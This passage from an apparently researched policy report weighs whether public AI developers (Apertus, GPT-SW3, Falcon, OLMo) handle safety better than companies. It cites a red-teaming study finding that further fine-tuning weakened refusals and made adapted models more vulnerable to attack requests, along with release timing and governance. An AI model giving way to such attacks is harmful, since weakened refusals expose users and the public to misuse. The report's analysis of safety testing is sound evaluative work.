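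The best comparison in the study suggests that further training, rather than public funding, explains the public developers' poor results. SCBX, a private Thai company, trained Llama3-8B further for Thai speakers, and its model also became two to three times as vulnerable. A public institute had the same problem after adapting the same model to a local language. Earlier research also found that even harmless further training weakened refusals. Developers who adapt a foreign model should therefore repeat its safety training, whether their funding is public or private.

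AI Sweden's model did no better than the original Llama on this study's questions about Norwegian society. It answered 61.4% correctly, compared with 62.4% for Llama, a difference of about one question. The test may be unfair to a Swedish developer because it included no Swedish questions. But a town that chose the model for its Nordic knowledge could have ended up with weaker safeguards and no better knowledge of Norwegian customs.

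The study is only weak evidence about public funding because it used a single method of attack and only ten requests, though it included 75 versions of each. The Swiss comparison of 20 models is better evidence because it included more public models and used a standard set of requests. Its scores for public and commercial developers overlapped.

### Would removing the profit motive help?

Supporters of public AI can argue that profit drives companies to take risks. A company that delays a model may lose customers and investors to a rival, so even careful managers have reason to weaken their standards. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe this pattern when they criticise companies for making pauses depend on what competitors do. A university has no market share to lose, so it can delay a model, publish embarrassing results and accept weaker performance to respect other people's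 rights.

Apertus supports part of this argument. The team respected website opt-outs and data licences even though this reduced the model's performance somewhat. A company selling access to the model would have had a stronger reason to keep the data. AI Sweden also held back the full release of GPT-SW3 for almost ten months. A commercial developer might have worried about losing customers in that time.

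The argument is also strong for consumer products. Companies often earn more when people spend longer with a chatbot, and the reviewers mention lawsuits over self-harm as well as sexual companion chatbots. Current AI, a public-interest partnership, built its Apertus chatbot without trying to keep people online. This kind of safety may be the best case for public money, but it depends mostly on what the service encourages users to do rather than on the model, so a company could also build a manipulative chatbot on Apertus.

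For severe risks, the evidence is much weaker. No public developer has announced a model that passed a dangerous threshold, so nobody knows whether a public team would hold one back. Anthropic, which has investors, withheld Mythos from the general public. The Apertus team released version 1.5 with weaker safeguards in Serbian and published the full safety scores more than two months later. The model posed a modest risk and its testing had improved, so this doesn't show that the Swiss team was reckless. But a developer without a profit motive can still decide that releasing a model is more useful than delaying it.

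Public ownership also helps little when the state is the user people worry about. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all dropped earlier bans on military use and sought defence work, according to the Future of Life Institute. A company can refuse such a contract, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its model. TII would find it much harder to refuse the same demand from its owner, the government of Abu Dhabi. The Swiss professors are more independent, but they can't refuse any user because they have released Apertus to everyone.

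### Do governments create pressures of their own?

Sceptics can reply that public developers compete too, but for prestige and political support. A minister who has announced a national model wants it launched, preferably before neighbouring countries launch theirs. Researchers want to publish, and a team whose grant is about to end has to show that the money produced something. These pressures could be worse than commercial ones, because a public project may have no customers to complain about a bad model.

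There is good evidence that prestige matters to these projects. TII presented Falcon as proof of the UAE's leading position in AI, and the European Commission wants EUROPA to strengthen Europe's own ability to build advanced models. The evidence that prestige made anyone less careful is much weaker. The public record of the four main models doesn't show any team skipping a safety test to beat another country. The Swiss team became more careful, testing version 1.5 much more thoroughly than the first version and giving outside experts early access.

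Small budgets are a more convincing worry. AI Sweden had no money to support GPT-SW3 after release. In the United States, NSF official Ellen Zegura expects her agency "will be priced out" of the most advanced capabilities, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wants researchers to have access one level below the frontier, close enough to develop ideas that could later work on the largest systems. Staying below the frontier may well limit severe risks, but public researchers will keep working with models not far behind the most dangerous ones, on much smaller safety budgets.

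OLMo shows how quickly a project can weaken when its funder changes plans. The Decoder reports that Ai2's main backer now prefers applied AI to costly foundation models and is replacing yearly funding with funding for individual proposals. In March 2026, Ai2 lost its former chief executive and the head of OLMo, among others, to Microsoft. 陳's *開源AI在美國涼了！Ai2大砍投入資金 核心團隊幾乎全員投奔微軟* reports that Ai2's chair admitted a non-profit can hardly compete on charitable money with companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on frontier models. Ai2's interim head promised to continue the project with Nvidia and the NSF, but the people who understood the model best had left, taking with them some of the knowledge needed to fix a safety problem.

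The same could easily happen to a public project. The NSF and Nvidia project is worth about $30 million a year over five years, roughly five times the ETH Board's yearly cash grant to the Swiss AI Initiative, though the Swiss also have a supercomputer. Microsoft could comfortably afford to hire several of the people who know Apertus best. A government that wants its model to stay safe after release therefore needs to pay for permanent staff as well as training runs.

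A small budget does not justify weak governance, however. Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between typical and best practice in areas such as naming a senior risk officer and arranging an internal audit, neither of which requires supercomputer time. The ETH Board expected openness from the project it funded and got an unusually open model, so it could reasonably make the next grant depend on appointing a risk officer who doesn't lead the project and can delay a release.
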